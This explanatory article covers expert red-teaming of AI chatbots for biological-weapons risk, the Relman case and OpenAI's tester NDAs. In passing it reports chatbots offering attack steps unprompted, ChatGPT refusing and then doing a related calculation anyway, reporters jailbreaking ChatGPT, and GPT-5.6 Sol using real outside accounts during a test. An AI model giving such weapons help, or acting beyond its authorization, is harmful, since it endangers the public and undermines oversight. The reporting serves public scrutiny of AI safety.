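# Confidentiality Agreements and the Reporting of Biological Risks from AI Models

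## How outside experts test AI models for biological misuse, and why names are withheld

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text that includes a great deal of published biology. An answer that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help someone build a weapon. The companies that develop the most capable models therefore test them for biological misuse before release, and they hire outside biologists and biosecurity specialists for part of that work. These testers usually sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which they promise not to reveal information that the other party defines as confidential. Some, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, have publicly described alarming answers without naming the model.

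### Why developers hire outside biologists

Telling a good answer from a bad one takes a biologist, often one who specializes in the topic. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The system card says that reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while the others carried them forward. Several experts who tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, told Anthropic that it helped most on the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might partly be an illusion, since people have trouble spotting mistakes outside their own specialty.

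The testers' independence also matters because a company about to launch a model has an incentive to accept reassuring results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the benefits of outside assessment.

The least structured form of testing is open-ended probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. The panel then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output to test its safeguards.

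Anthropic uses the words differently. Its "expert red teaming" mostly tests what a model can do. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists worked through weapon scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offers insights few experts in the world could. So a scientist who says they "red-teamed" a chatbot may have broken through its safeguards or used a version that had none.

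Organisations also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One well-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, poses practical laboratory problems. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on every new model, but they become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. High scores can also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic plans to retire one SecureBio benchmark on which models design DNA, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a living cell.

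Sometimes outside experts review the developer's methods instead of testing the model themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, the company retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat that work. OpenAI instead shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, changed parts of the procedure on their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations.

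The most laborious test is the uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with or without a model and experts grade the results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven developers, with running one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

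### Which version the expert sees

Outside testers rarely work with the version of a model that the public later uses. They get a pre-release checkpoint, a copy saved during training, which may continue for weeks afterwards. Biologists often also get a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer every request, so that refusals don't hide what information the model can provide.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests on several checkpoints, but gave the human experts a helpful-only version of an early one because their work took longer. It judged from the automated scores that this checkpoint was about as capable as the final model. For the next model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that it had not directly compared the tested version with the final model but expected them to be similar. A tester's account of a frightening answer from a helpful-only checkpoint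 therefore doesn't show that a paying customer could get the same answer. A later checkpoint may also be more capable than the one the tester saw.

These tests all try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other sources such as web search. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it as a non-expert's added ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The result depends on the comparison, and developers choose different ones. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether a checkpoint of its Beam model helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded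 that neither gave material uplift, but acknowledged that the study was small, lacked statistical significance and contained a large outlier. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect.

### What the trials have found so far

Chatbots give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of hard problems to 57 biology novices, some of whom had chatbots and some only the internet. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

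*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, without an instructor, attempting tasks that model the making of a virus, using a harmless one. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The chatbot group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility of no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

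The trial's transcripts suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from doing the work, was only part of why participants failed. Many readers had taken the result as proof that this knowledge stands between a chatbot user and a weapon. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) rechecked the chat logs and notebooks for one task, in which 12 people with chatbots had succeeded. The original coding implied that 56 had chosen the right materials, so most had presumably failed at the hands-on work. The new count found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, which puts the success rate among them at 41%. Bad advice from the models explains some of the failure, and the 2026 models that the team tried no longer make several of the same mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler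 Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their argument rests on laboratory experience, and no trial has yet repeated the eight-week study with current models. One of the trial's researchers wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

A test in which people plan an attack on paper falls somewhere between a quiz and a laboratory experiment. In the biology part of the study by Gupta and colleagues, 139 people with a little college biology wrote plans with or without an unnamed pre-release model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The study found no material uplift in biology, even though the graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the assisted plans. The threshold for material uplift was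 high, because the gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan.

People with training may be more worrying than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university biology can gain more from AI than novices, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mainly gain speed and breadth. Anthropic's trials roughly fit this pattern. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recreating a known virus, and graders checked it for 18 errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used an older Claude model, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Two months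 later, Anthropic reported an exercise on defending crops against an invented disease, in which two of three teams of general microbiologists with Mythos 5 beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

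These groups are small, and a crop-defence exercise is quite different from making a weapon. Still, Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company treats its more recent Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known weapons but not novel ones. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and no expert who has tested Anthropic's models has yet given the top score. Most of the evidence on trained users comes from documents like these, which the developer writes about its own product, so an outsider's account is worth having.

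Researchers cannot test an AI model by letting someone try to build a biological weapon with its help. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing such weapons, and many countries make both a crime, so researchers can only grade plans or work with harmless stand-ins. Gupta and colleagues call the resulting artificiality "an irreducible property" of the field. Developers must therefore make decisions with incomplete evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

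### What an NDA protects

Much of what a developer wants to keep confidential is ordinary business information. Competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do and when it will come out. Testers may also see trade secrets, information that is commercially valuable because rivals don't have it. OpenAI has given some outside groups direct access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which could reveal a good deal about how the company trains the model.

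The case for withholding security details is stronger. A helpful-only model is close to what the safeguards exist to keep from the public, so a developer has good reason to hide where it is kept and how testers reach it. A precise description of how a filter detects dangerous questions would also help people get around the filter.

OpenAI says it requires an NDA for access because the agreement allows it to share material that it would otherwise keep in-house. This argument has some merit, since a biologist who refuses to sign can still test commercially available models but will probably never see a helpful-only checkpoint, and the public would lose whatever that biologist might have found. The problem is that OpenAI's published terms also make the outputs of unreleased models confidential. A finding about biological risk may matter most after launch, when information such as the launch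 date is no longer sensitive.

### Four reasons for leaving something out

Even without an NDA, a scientist may leave a detail out of a public account because it is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could misuse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2011. Accuracy adds to the danger, since a wrong recipe mostly endangers whoever follows it. The risk also depends on who receives the information. A detail that would be reckless to print in a newspaper may be useful to a vaccine laboratory, so a scientist could share it with the laboratory without publishing it.

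Testers may also ask journalists for anonymity because they fear for their careers, even if nobody has threatened them. Testing contracts and early access come from the same few companies whose models they might criticise. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and makes no payment conditional on the result. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but a tester may still worry about not being invited back.

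Governments decide matters of national security and treaty law. A state may classify its research on biological defence, and weapons laws can restrict what a scientist shares, regardless of what the developer or the scientist wants.

Suppose a virologist, Ruth Hale, spends two weeks testing an unreleased chatbot, and it gives her a shortcut for growing a dangerous pathogen. She knows from earlier government work about classified experiments that bear on whether the shortcut would work. She tells a reporter, and the newspaper reports that an unnamed scientist saw an unnamed AI model give troubling advice about an unnamed pathogen, and that the scientist would not discuss whether the advice was sound.

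Hale did not name the model because her NDA forbids it, though the developer could release her from that restriction with a single letter. The letter would not lead her to name the pathogen, which she withheld as an information hazard on the advice of biosecurity reviewers. They might change their advice if a good treatment appeared or if she were disclosing the name only to a vetted laboratory. She withheld her own name because she worries about future work, and only she can decide to give it. The data on whether the shortcut works will stay secret until the government that classified them decides to release them.

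In practice, one detail can be sensitive for two reasons. Once the chatbot is on sale, its name may also become a hazard, because it would tell a malicious reader which chatbot to ask. The newspaper's readers see only the blanks, so they can't tell which ones the company could fill in.

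## David Relman's test of an unnamed chatbot

In summer 2025 an AI company hired David Relman to test a chatbot it had not yet released. Relman is a professor of medicine and microbiology at Stanford University and has advised the US government on biological threats. His university biography, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *David Relman*, also lists him as chief of infectious diseases at the veterans' health care system in Palo Alto.

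One evening, working at home, Relman got an answer that upset him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. By his account, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen more dangerous, then described how someone might release it in a public place, harm as many people as possible and escape. Relman said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". SFist, a San Francisco news site, also noted that the chatbot offered some of these steps without prompting. Such unprompted advice could help people who wouldn't know what to ask.

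The company added some safeguards after the test. Relman thought they were insufficient.

The public learned of all this on 29 April 2026 from Gabriel J.X. Dance's *New York Times* article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. The Malaysian newspaper *The Star* also carried the full text, under the title *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Relman told the *Times* that a confidentiality agreement with the chatbot's maker kept him from naming the product. He also asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and some other details because he feared that they might inspire an attack, not because of the agreement.

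Some retellings did not make this distinction. Futurism's *Bug Tester* said Relman refused to give specifics because he was so shaken. Readers who think he kept quiet only out of caution will not wonder whether the company could have let him say more. *Bug Tester* also described the chatbot's instructions as viable, although the *Times* did not report that anyone had assessed whether they would work.

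### Two scientists who named the product

Other scientists in the *Times* report withheld different things. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the newspaper conversations with three chatbots and named each one. OpenAI's ChatGPT had discussed spreading material from the air over an American city, Google's Gemini had ranked threats to livestock by the damage they could do, and Anthropic's Claude had produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt withheld other chats that he considered too dangerous to share.

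Esvelt has worked as a consultant for both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Dance reported, so having done paid work for a developer does not by itself stop a scientist from criticising its products by name. The *Times* did not report what agreements Esvelt had signed, but it presented the conversations that he and others shared as evidence of what publicly available models can do. The models' public availability probably explains much of the difference from Relman's case, since a company can hardly treat a conversation that any customer could have as a secret.

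The other scientist, who works in the Midwest, named the product but stayed anonymous because he feared professional reprisal. He had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. It returned about 8,000 words. He told the *Times* that the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm.

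Leaving out the product's name hinders checking more than leaving out the tester's name. A tester's name helps readers judge how far to trust the tester, but the name of a product on sale lets readers, or at least specialists, test it themselves.

### How the companies answered

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the *Times* that they keep improving their systems to balance risks and benefits, and that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. They also responded to some of the examples individually.

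Google said its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's chats, which came from an earlier version of Gemini, and found the information public and harmless. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the Midwestern scientist's. Outsiders can test that claim about the newest models. The *Times* presented it alongside a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology questions.

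Esvelt believed that a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin for use against people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, saying that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act. She said Anthropic has set Claude to refuse biology questions aggressively and accepts that it will refuse some harmless ones.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the example of spreading material from the air did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". In that chat ChatGPT had first declined to help, on the ground that the information would be too easy to misuse, and had then carried out a closely related calculation anyway. (The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed this in the article. OpenAI denies the claims.)

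Because Esvelt had named the products, the journalists could also test them. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the *Times* asked about it, the current version refused but suggested continuing with an older version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic had intended the switch, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Readers of the article could therefore learn about the fix, the gap in it and the company's explanation, and judge that explanation in light of the older version's response.

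The reporters also used a standard technique to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. The chatbot then discussed the virus behind a demonstration that Esvelt had helped prepare for the White House in 2023. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards to a "flimsy wooden fence". OpenAI said it regularly monitors for such weaknesses.

### What the experts made of the transcripts

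The *Times* showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and reported individual comments from some of them, but no joint verdict or score. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist who used to work in a high-security American laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He believed that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

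Others pointed to published research, such as a test on which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists and a study in *Science* of how companies screen DNA orders. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus from instructions, and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he too worried about experienced people using AI.

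The experts and the companies were partly answering different questions. The companies considered whether a chat gave someone enough to cause harm, while Kuhn considered whether it would help a person who already had most of the skills. Both sides could be right about the same chat, because a transcript that falls far short of a working plan can still save a trained attacker time. The trials of trained users described earlier suggest that Kuhn's question deserves at least as much attention.

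### What outsiders could check in Relman's case

The table compares what the *Times* report gave its readers for each of the three scientists.

| | Relman | Esvelt | Midwestern scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Withheld because of a contract | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Google's Deep Research |
| Tester's name | Public | Public | Withheld for fear of reprisal |
| Company's reply | None that readers can match to the test | From all three companies | From Google |
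| Reading by outside experts | Not reported | Yes | Probably |
| Evidence of a repair | Relman's word that the company added some safeguards | Reporters tried one repair to Claude | Google's word that its newest models refuse |

Relman declined to name the chatbot, and the *Times* published no response to his account from its maker. The three companies' general reply concerned the chats that scientists had shared with the newspaper. The *Times* did not report whether Relman's conversation was among those chats, or whether the company that hired him was one of the three.

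The seven experts could in principle have read Relman's conversation with the names of the product and the pathogen blacked out. Sharing even that version might have broken his confidentiality agreement, since such agreements can cover a model's answers as well as its identity.

There are still decent reasons to believe Relman. He knows the field and let himself be named in the story. The *Times* also had transcripts from commercial products that Hanke found realistic, so an answer like the one Relman described is plausible.

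It is much harder to tell how good the chatbot's advice was. Some of the advice that alarmed Relman concerned planning an attack, which is outside his field of microbiology, and Anthropic's testers have reported that a model seemed most helpful on the subjects they knew least about. The *Times* also did not report whether Relman's version had the safeguards intended for customers. If he was using a helpful-only model, its developer meant it to answer such questions, and the alarming part would be how much dangerous information it could provide.

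### Reactions since April 2026

No legislator or AI company appears to have publicly addressed Relman's test, and Relman does not appear to have named the chatbot since. The nearest thing to an industry response was an open letter to Congress in early June, described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed it, along with dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barrier that has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records of them.

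In February, two months before the *Times* published Relman's account, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on the same subject as the letter, so the letter was hardly a reply to him. Screening DNA orders is a sensible precaution regardless of a chatbot's output, but it places the new duties on the companies that sell DNA, some of which also signed the letter.

Quartz (2026) reported that the letter argued that voluntary screening was insufficient and that the country needed a consistent national standard. One could argue the same about testing AI models. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in September that AI companies voluntarily consulted federal officials about risks, and that more people were calling for the government to review new models itself. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security,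 told them that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. He was not asking for every finding to be public. A regulator could know which chatbot Relman tested, and make sure the company repaired it, without telling anyone else.

In spring 2026 the US government was poorly equipped for that role. The *Times* reported that several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch in 2025 and that nobody had replaced them. A White House official said in response that some staff at the council and at several agencies were still working on biological defence.

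### Should Relman have been free to name the chatbot?

Esvelt and other scientists told the *Times* that they worry about giving attackers a road map, but hope that public scrutiny will push companies to make their products safer. The argument for naming the chatbot is that public scrutiny can't do much if the public doesn't know which company made it.

Other scientists can't repeat Relman's test of an unnamed chatbot. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, so one conversation doesn't establish how the product usually behaves. Naming the chatbot might not make the test repeatable, because the version Relman saw may never have gone on sale. Developers usually change a model before launch, and they sometimes cancel the release altogether. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI dropped the release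 of a new model called Astra in September 2026. The company said that the model hadn't quite met its standard for staying within scope and authorization, a problem unrelated to biology.

This reply is strictly correct, since anyone who tried the version on sale would be running a new test. But the new test would show whether the product people can use gives such answers, which is what the public most wants to know. A bigger obstacle is that Relman's questions are hazardous, so he could not publish them along with the chatbot's name, though a vetted laboratory could have both the questions and the name.

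Customers can't compare products either. A university choosing a chatbot for its students learns from Relman only that one product did something alarming before its release. Naming it would help less than it seems, because Relman's account covers a single model. A rival might have done just as badly on the same questions, and a company that had never hired a biologist would look safe by comparison. If companies that paid for demanding tests suffered when newspapers named them, they might start to prefer easier ones. A fair comparison puts the same questions to every product, as the report on refusals cited by the *Times* did. Researchers can do this with models on sale, without signing a confidentiality agreement.

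Naming the company would make it more likely to respond. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons during the previous summer. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, which changes how readers interpret the number. Relman's account has no such clarification from the company. If he misunderstood something, or if the company later fixed everything he complained about, readers won't find out unless the company identifies itself.

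Companies' answers can offer little detail. Much of their response to the *Times* about the named chats was that the information was public or not detailed enough to be dangerous. Google said it did not have enough information to comment on a man in India whom police accused of preparing a poison with advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. A full rebuttal might also require a company to release parts of a transcript that nobody should publish. Even so, Google's statement about its newest models and Anthropic's explanation of the older Claude gave outsiders specific claims to test and dispute.

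The public most needs to know whether the company fixed the flaw. Relman said that the added safeguards were insufficient, and nothing public shows whether the company has improved them since. But the chatbot's name would be most useful to an attacker in the situation that worries Relman, when the product is on sale and its safeguards are still weak.

A determined attacker could try all the leading chatbots without knowing which one Relman tested, since there are only a handful. Esvelt and the *Times* evidently thought it acceptable to print product names once they had removed the dangerous details. But every attempt carries some risk of getting caught, and knowing the name could reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) described five cases, made public in September 2026, in which Anthropic had caught researchers using Claude for work that could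 have supported the development of biological weapons. In one of them, Claude refused a request from a group tied to a military research institute, and the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name that model or disclose whether it had answered.

That episode partly supports both sides. Some people do look for a more permissive model, so publishing a name could save them time. But this group found one without a newspaper's help, and because Anthropic didn't name the model, the public can't ask its maker whether it has tightened its safeguards.

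The risk also shrinks with time, because the company may repair or withdraw the model. After that, the name is of little use to an attacker, but it would still help the public judge how the company had behaved. The danger is therefore a reason to delay naming a model, but not to keep the name secret for good. A company that repairs a model would also have to withdraw the old version, since the *Times* found an older Claude still answering questions that the newer one refused.

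Other developers also have a reason to want the chatbot named. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, applies the findings of experts hired by AI companies to "major AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude". An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not present it as an official view. It still shows how easily findings about one unnamed product can be applied to the others. A developer with excellent safeguards then gets the same blame as the one that hired Relman, and so has less to gain from its extra work. There is some basis for suspecting all three chatbots, since Esvelt got troubling answers from each, but readers can't tell which companies have minor problems and which have serious ones. The other companies can't easily clear themselves,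 because if all but one denied having hired Relman, their denials would identify the one that did.

The companies' best argument is that confidentiality gives experts access to models they might not otherwise see. Relman tested the chatbot before its release, when a warning could still change the product, and by his account the company did add safeguards afterwards. If he had insisted on the right to name the chatbot, the company might have hired someone more accommodating, or nobody. Esvelt, who wants companies to restrict much more biological information to approved users, told the *Times* that companies can't fix a problem if no expert warns them about it. A rule that let testers speak more freely could easily make the public worse off if companies responded by giving them less to test.

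It's unclear what a developer would do if a tester of an unreleased model asked for the right to name it publicly. Esvelt consulted for two of the three developers he named, which suggests that they will sometimes work with outspoken people. But the chats he made public apparently came from released products, and the Midwestern scientist was worried enough about his career to stay anonymous.

An NDA could protect business and security details and still let the tester name the product after it has gone on sale and the company has had a fixed period to repair it. The hazardous biology would stay out of the newspaper, as it did in April 2026. The company would mainly lose some protection for its reputation, which is a weak reason for secrecy when the subject is mass casualties. Some developers might give outsiders less access on those terms, and the size of that drawback would depend on how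 much less. Neither Relman nor the company appears to have published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it already contains such an exception.

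## OpenAI's published confidentiality terms

Relman's contract is private, but on 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from the contracts that outside testers sign before they examine an unreleased model. The excerpts are in an appendix to its post on external testing. No other large developer appears to have published the wording of its contracts.

The appendix has three passages from more than one agreement. Two call the tester a "Supplier", while the third mentions a "Researcher" and uses different terms throughout. OpenAI calls the passages illustrative and has not published a whole contract. They can be treated as parts of a supplier contract and a researcher contract, although the two supplier passages might come from separate documents. In the published passages, only the researcher contract has a time limit.

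### What a tester has to keep secret

The supplier contract covers anything about OpenAI that a tester learns through the work, including its finances, products, customers, suppliers and research. Many companies' NDAs with contractors are similarly broad.

The contract also makes testers' own results confidential, which may surprise scientists. It lists the "Supplier Work Product" as confidential alongside OpenAI's business information. OpenAI left the definition of that phrase out of the appendix, but another clause refers to work that the tester "created or discovered", which presumably includes transcripts, scores, notes and the final report. Testers may not own this material. Under the contract, they either keep the right to use it for research or receive a licence from OpenAI to do so, and OpenAI could license only work it owned.

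The contract's terms are also confidential, so a tester who tells a reporter "my contract forbids me to name the model" is arguably disclosing one of them. The appendix eased this problem a little, because anyone can now quote it. But a tester who confirmed signing the same terms might still reveal something OpenAI had not disclosed.

A separate clause covers "Non-Public Models" and everything they produce. OpenAI defines these as its models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that it has not released to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish, regardless of when the test took place. An answer covered by this clause in July can therefore be exempt from it in October if OpenAI has released the model to the general public by then.

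However, a checkpoint that OpenAI never sells stays non-public even when a closely related version is available to everyone. The researcher contract expressly excludes results from versions that the public never received, so it is hard to read the definition as making the whole model public once any version is released. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it tested and the one it released. Read strictly, wording like OpenAI's would keep the earlier version's answers secret even after a change that small.

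Developers don't sell helpful-only models to the public, so no product launch will free a biologist to discuss those models' answers.

Testers also promise to do whatever is reasonably necessary to prevent leaks. For an organisation, that can mean withholding information from some of its own staff. METR (2026) gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers.

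### OpenAI's power to approve publication

Under OpenAI's supplier contract, testers may use their work for noncommercial research, teaching and academic publication if they disclose nothing confidential and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. Even a paper with no confidential information therefore needs OpenAI's approval.

Publication review can be much weaker than this. A developer might only have the right to read and comment on a draft, or to remove its own trade secrets within a month. The clause OpenAI published sets no deadline for a reply and lists no grounds for refusal, so a tester who hears nothing back can't publish, though such limits may exist elsewhere in the contract. The appendix also doesn't include the penalties for publishing without permission.

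OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is narrower than the clause allows. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such reviews. When METR (2025) wrote about the tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR's conclusions stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring about how OpenAI treats established organisations, which could complain publicly if it abused the clause. An individual biologist has less leverage and would do better to get the limits on review in writing.

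OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need approval to publish results from before a model's release, but not results from their own tests on the released model. It had given the Future of Life Institute (2025) nearly the same answer a year earlier, so the appendix described an existing policy. In 2026 it still referred the Institute to the November post for details of its NDA.

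### The exceptions

Information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the tester. If OpenAI names an organisation in a system card, for example, that organisation can confirm that it tested the model. But the exception may not help a tester who disagrees with the company. If a system card reported that outside biologists found little uplift, a biologist on the panel who thought otherwise could repeat that statement but could not cite unpublished scores to dispute it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries before release to check their accuracy, though it has the final say over the system card.

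Testers may still use what they knew before the job and anything they rightfully get from someone else, so a virologist can keep discussing virology. Testers have to prove that the information came from one of these sources, so dated notes are worth keeping. The researcher contract also exempts information that a tester's organisation develops independently, using people who have had no access to OpenAI's material. This doesn't help an expert working alone, who has already seen the model's answers, but it could help an organisation that gives only a few of its staff access, as METR does.

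Two other exceptions in the researcher contract matter more. Researchers may publish information that results from a version OpenAI has made generally available, but only in noncommercial research or an academic publication. Most information also stops being confidential two years after its disclosure. But a trade secret stays confidential for as long as it remains one, and the appendix has no procedure for deciding what qualifies. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a single alarming answer from an obsolete model was valuable to its competitors. It could more easily argue this about the design of a filter or the method it used to train a helpful-only model.

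Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires. They must first try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A subpoena would probably qualify, but a voluntary letter to a health agency would not, because no law requires it. Some statutes may protect such a letter regardless of the contract.

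None of the published passages lets testers warn the authorities or the public about a danger on their own initiative. OpenAI can agree to disclose a problem quickly, and sometimes does. On 3 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told OpenAI that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had used real outside accounts and services during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day that named the model and the tester. The company promised to review its approach to outside testing, including "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes", but did not mention changing what testers may publish.

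### What a tester could tell a reporter

To see how the clauses apply, suppose OpenAI hires Ruth Hale, the invented virologist from earlier, in July 2026, and the checkpoint she tests gives her a dangerous answer. In September the company tells her how it has repaired the flaw, and she thinks the repair is too weak. In October OpenAI starts selling a changed version of the model. When a reporter calls her in April 2027, OpenAI has neither published anything about her test nor given her permission to discuss it.

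David Relman's contract is not public, and this example does not describe it. OpenAI's terms also offer no clue to which company hired him.

The table gives the most likely answers for that call, for the same call if OpenAI had released the exact checkpoint Hale tested, and for a call in August 2028, just over two years after the test.

| What Hale might say | April 2027, changed version on sale | April 2027, tested checkpoint on sale | August 2028, changed version on sale |
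|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Probably not | Probably not | Researcher contract: yes. Supplier contract: probably not |
| Who paid | Probably not | Probably not | Researcher contract: yes. Supplier contract: probably not |
| The model's name | Only as a product that anyone can buy | Only as a product that anyone can buy | Researcher contract: yes. Supplier contract: only as a product |
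| The dangerous answer | No | Unclear | Researcher contract: yes, unless it is a trade secret. Supplier contract: no |
| That the repair was too weak | Only from trying the product | Only from trying the product | Researcher contract: her full reasons from September. Supplier contract: only from trying the product |

In April 2027 Hale should probably not even confirm the test, because that would reveal information about OpenAI's products and research. Information about suppliers, including Hale, is confidential too. She should probably not disclose her fee either, because it is a term of her contract. She can talk about the product by name as freely as any customer, as long as she doesn't connect it with her test.

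A tester might want to tell a reporter that she tested an unnamed model for an unnamed company. The excerpts don't settle whether the contract allows this. The reporter would learn nothing about OpenAI, so it's hard to see what she would have disclosed. Describing the model's dangerous answer is riskier, because the contract makes a non-public model's outputs confidential even if she doesn't name the model. OpenAI might still choose not to sue, since a lawsuit would reveal that the model was its own.

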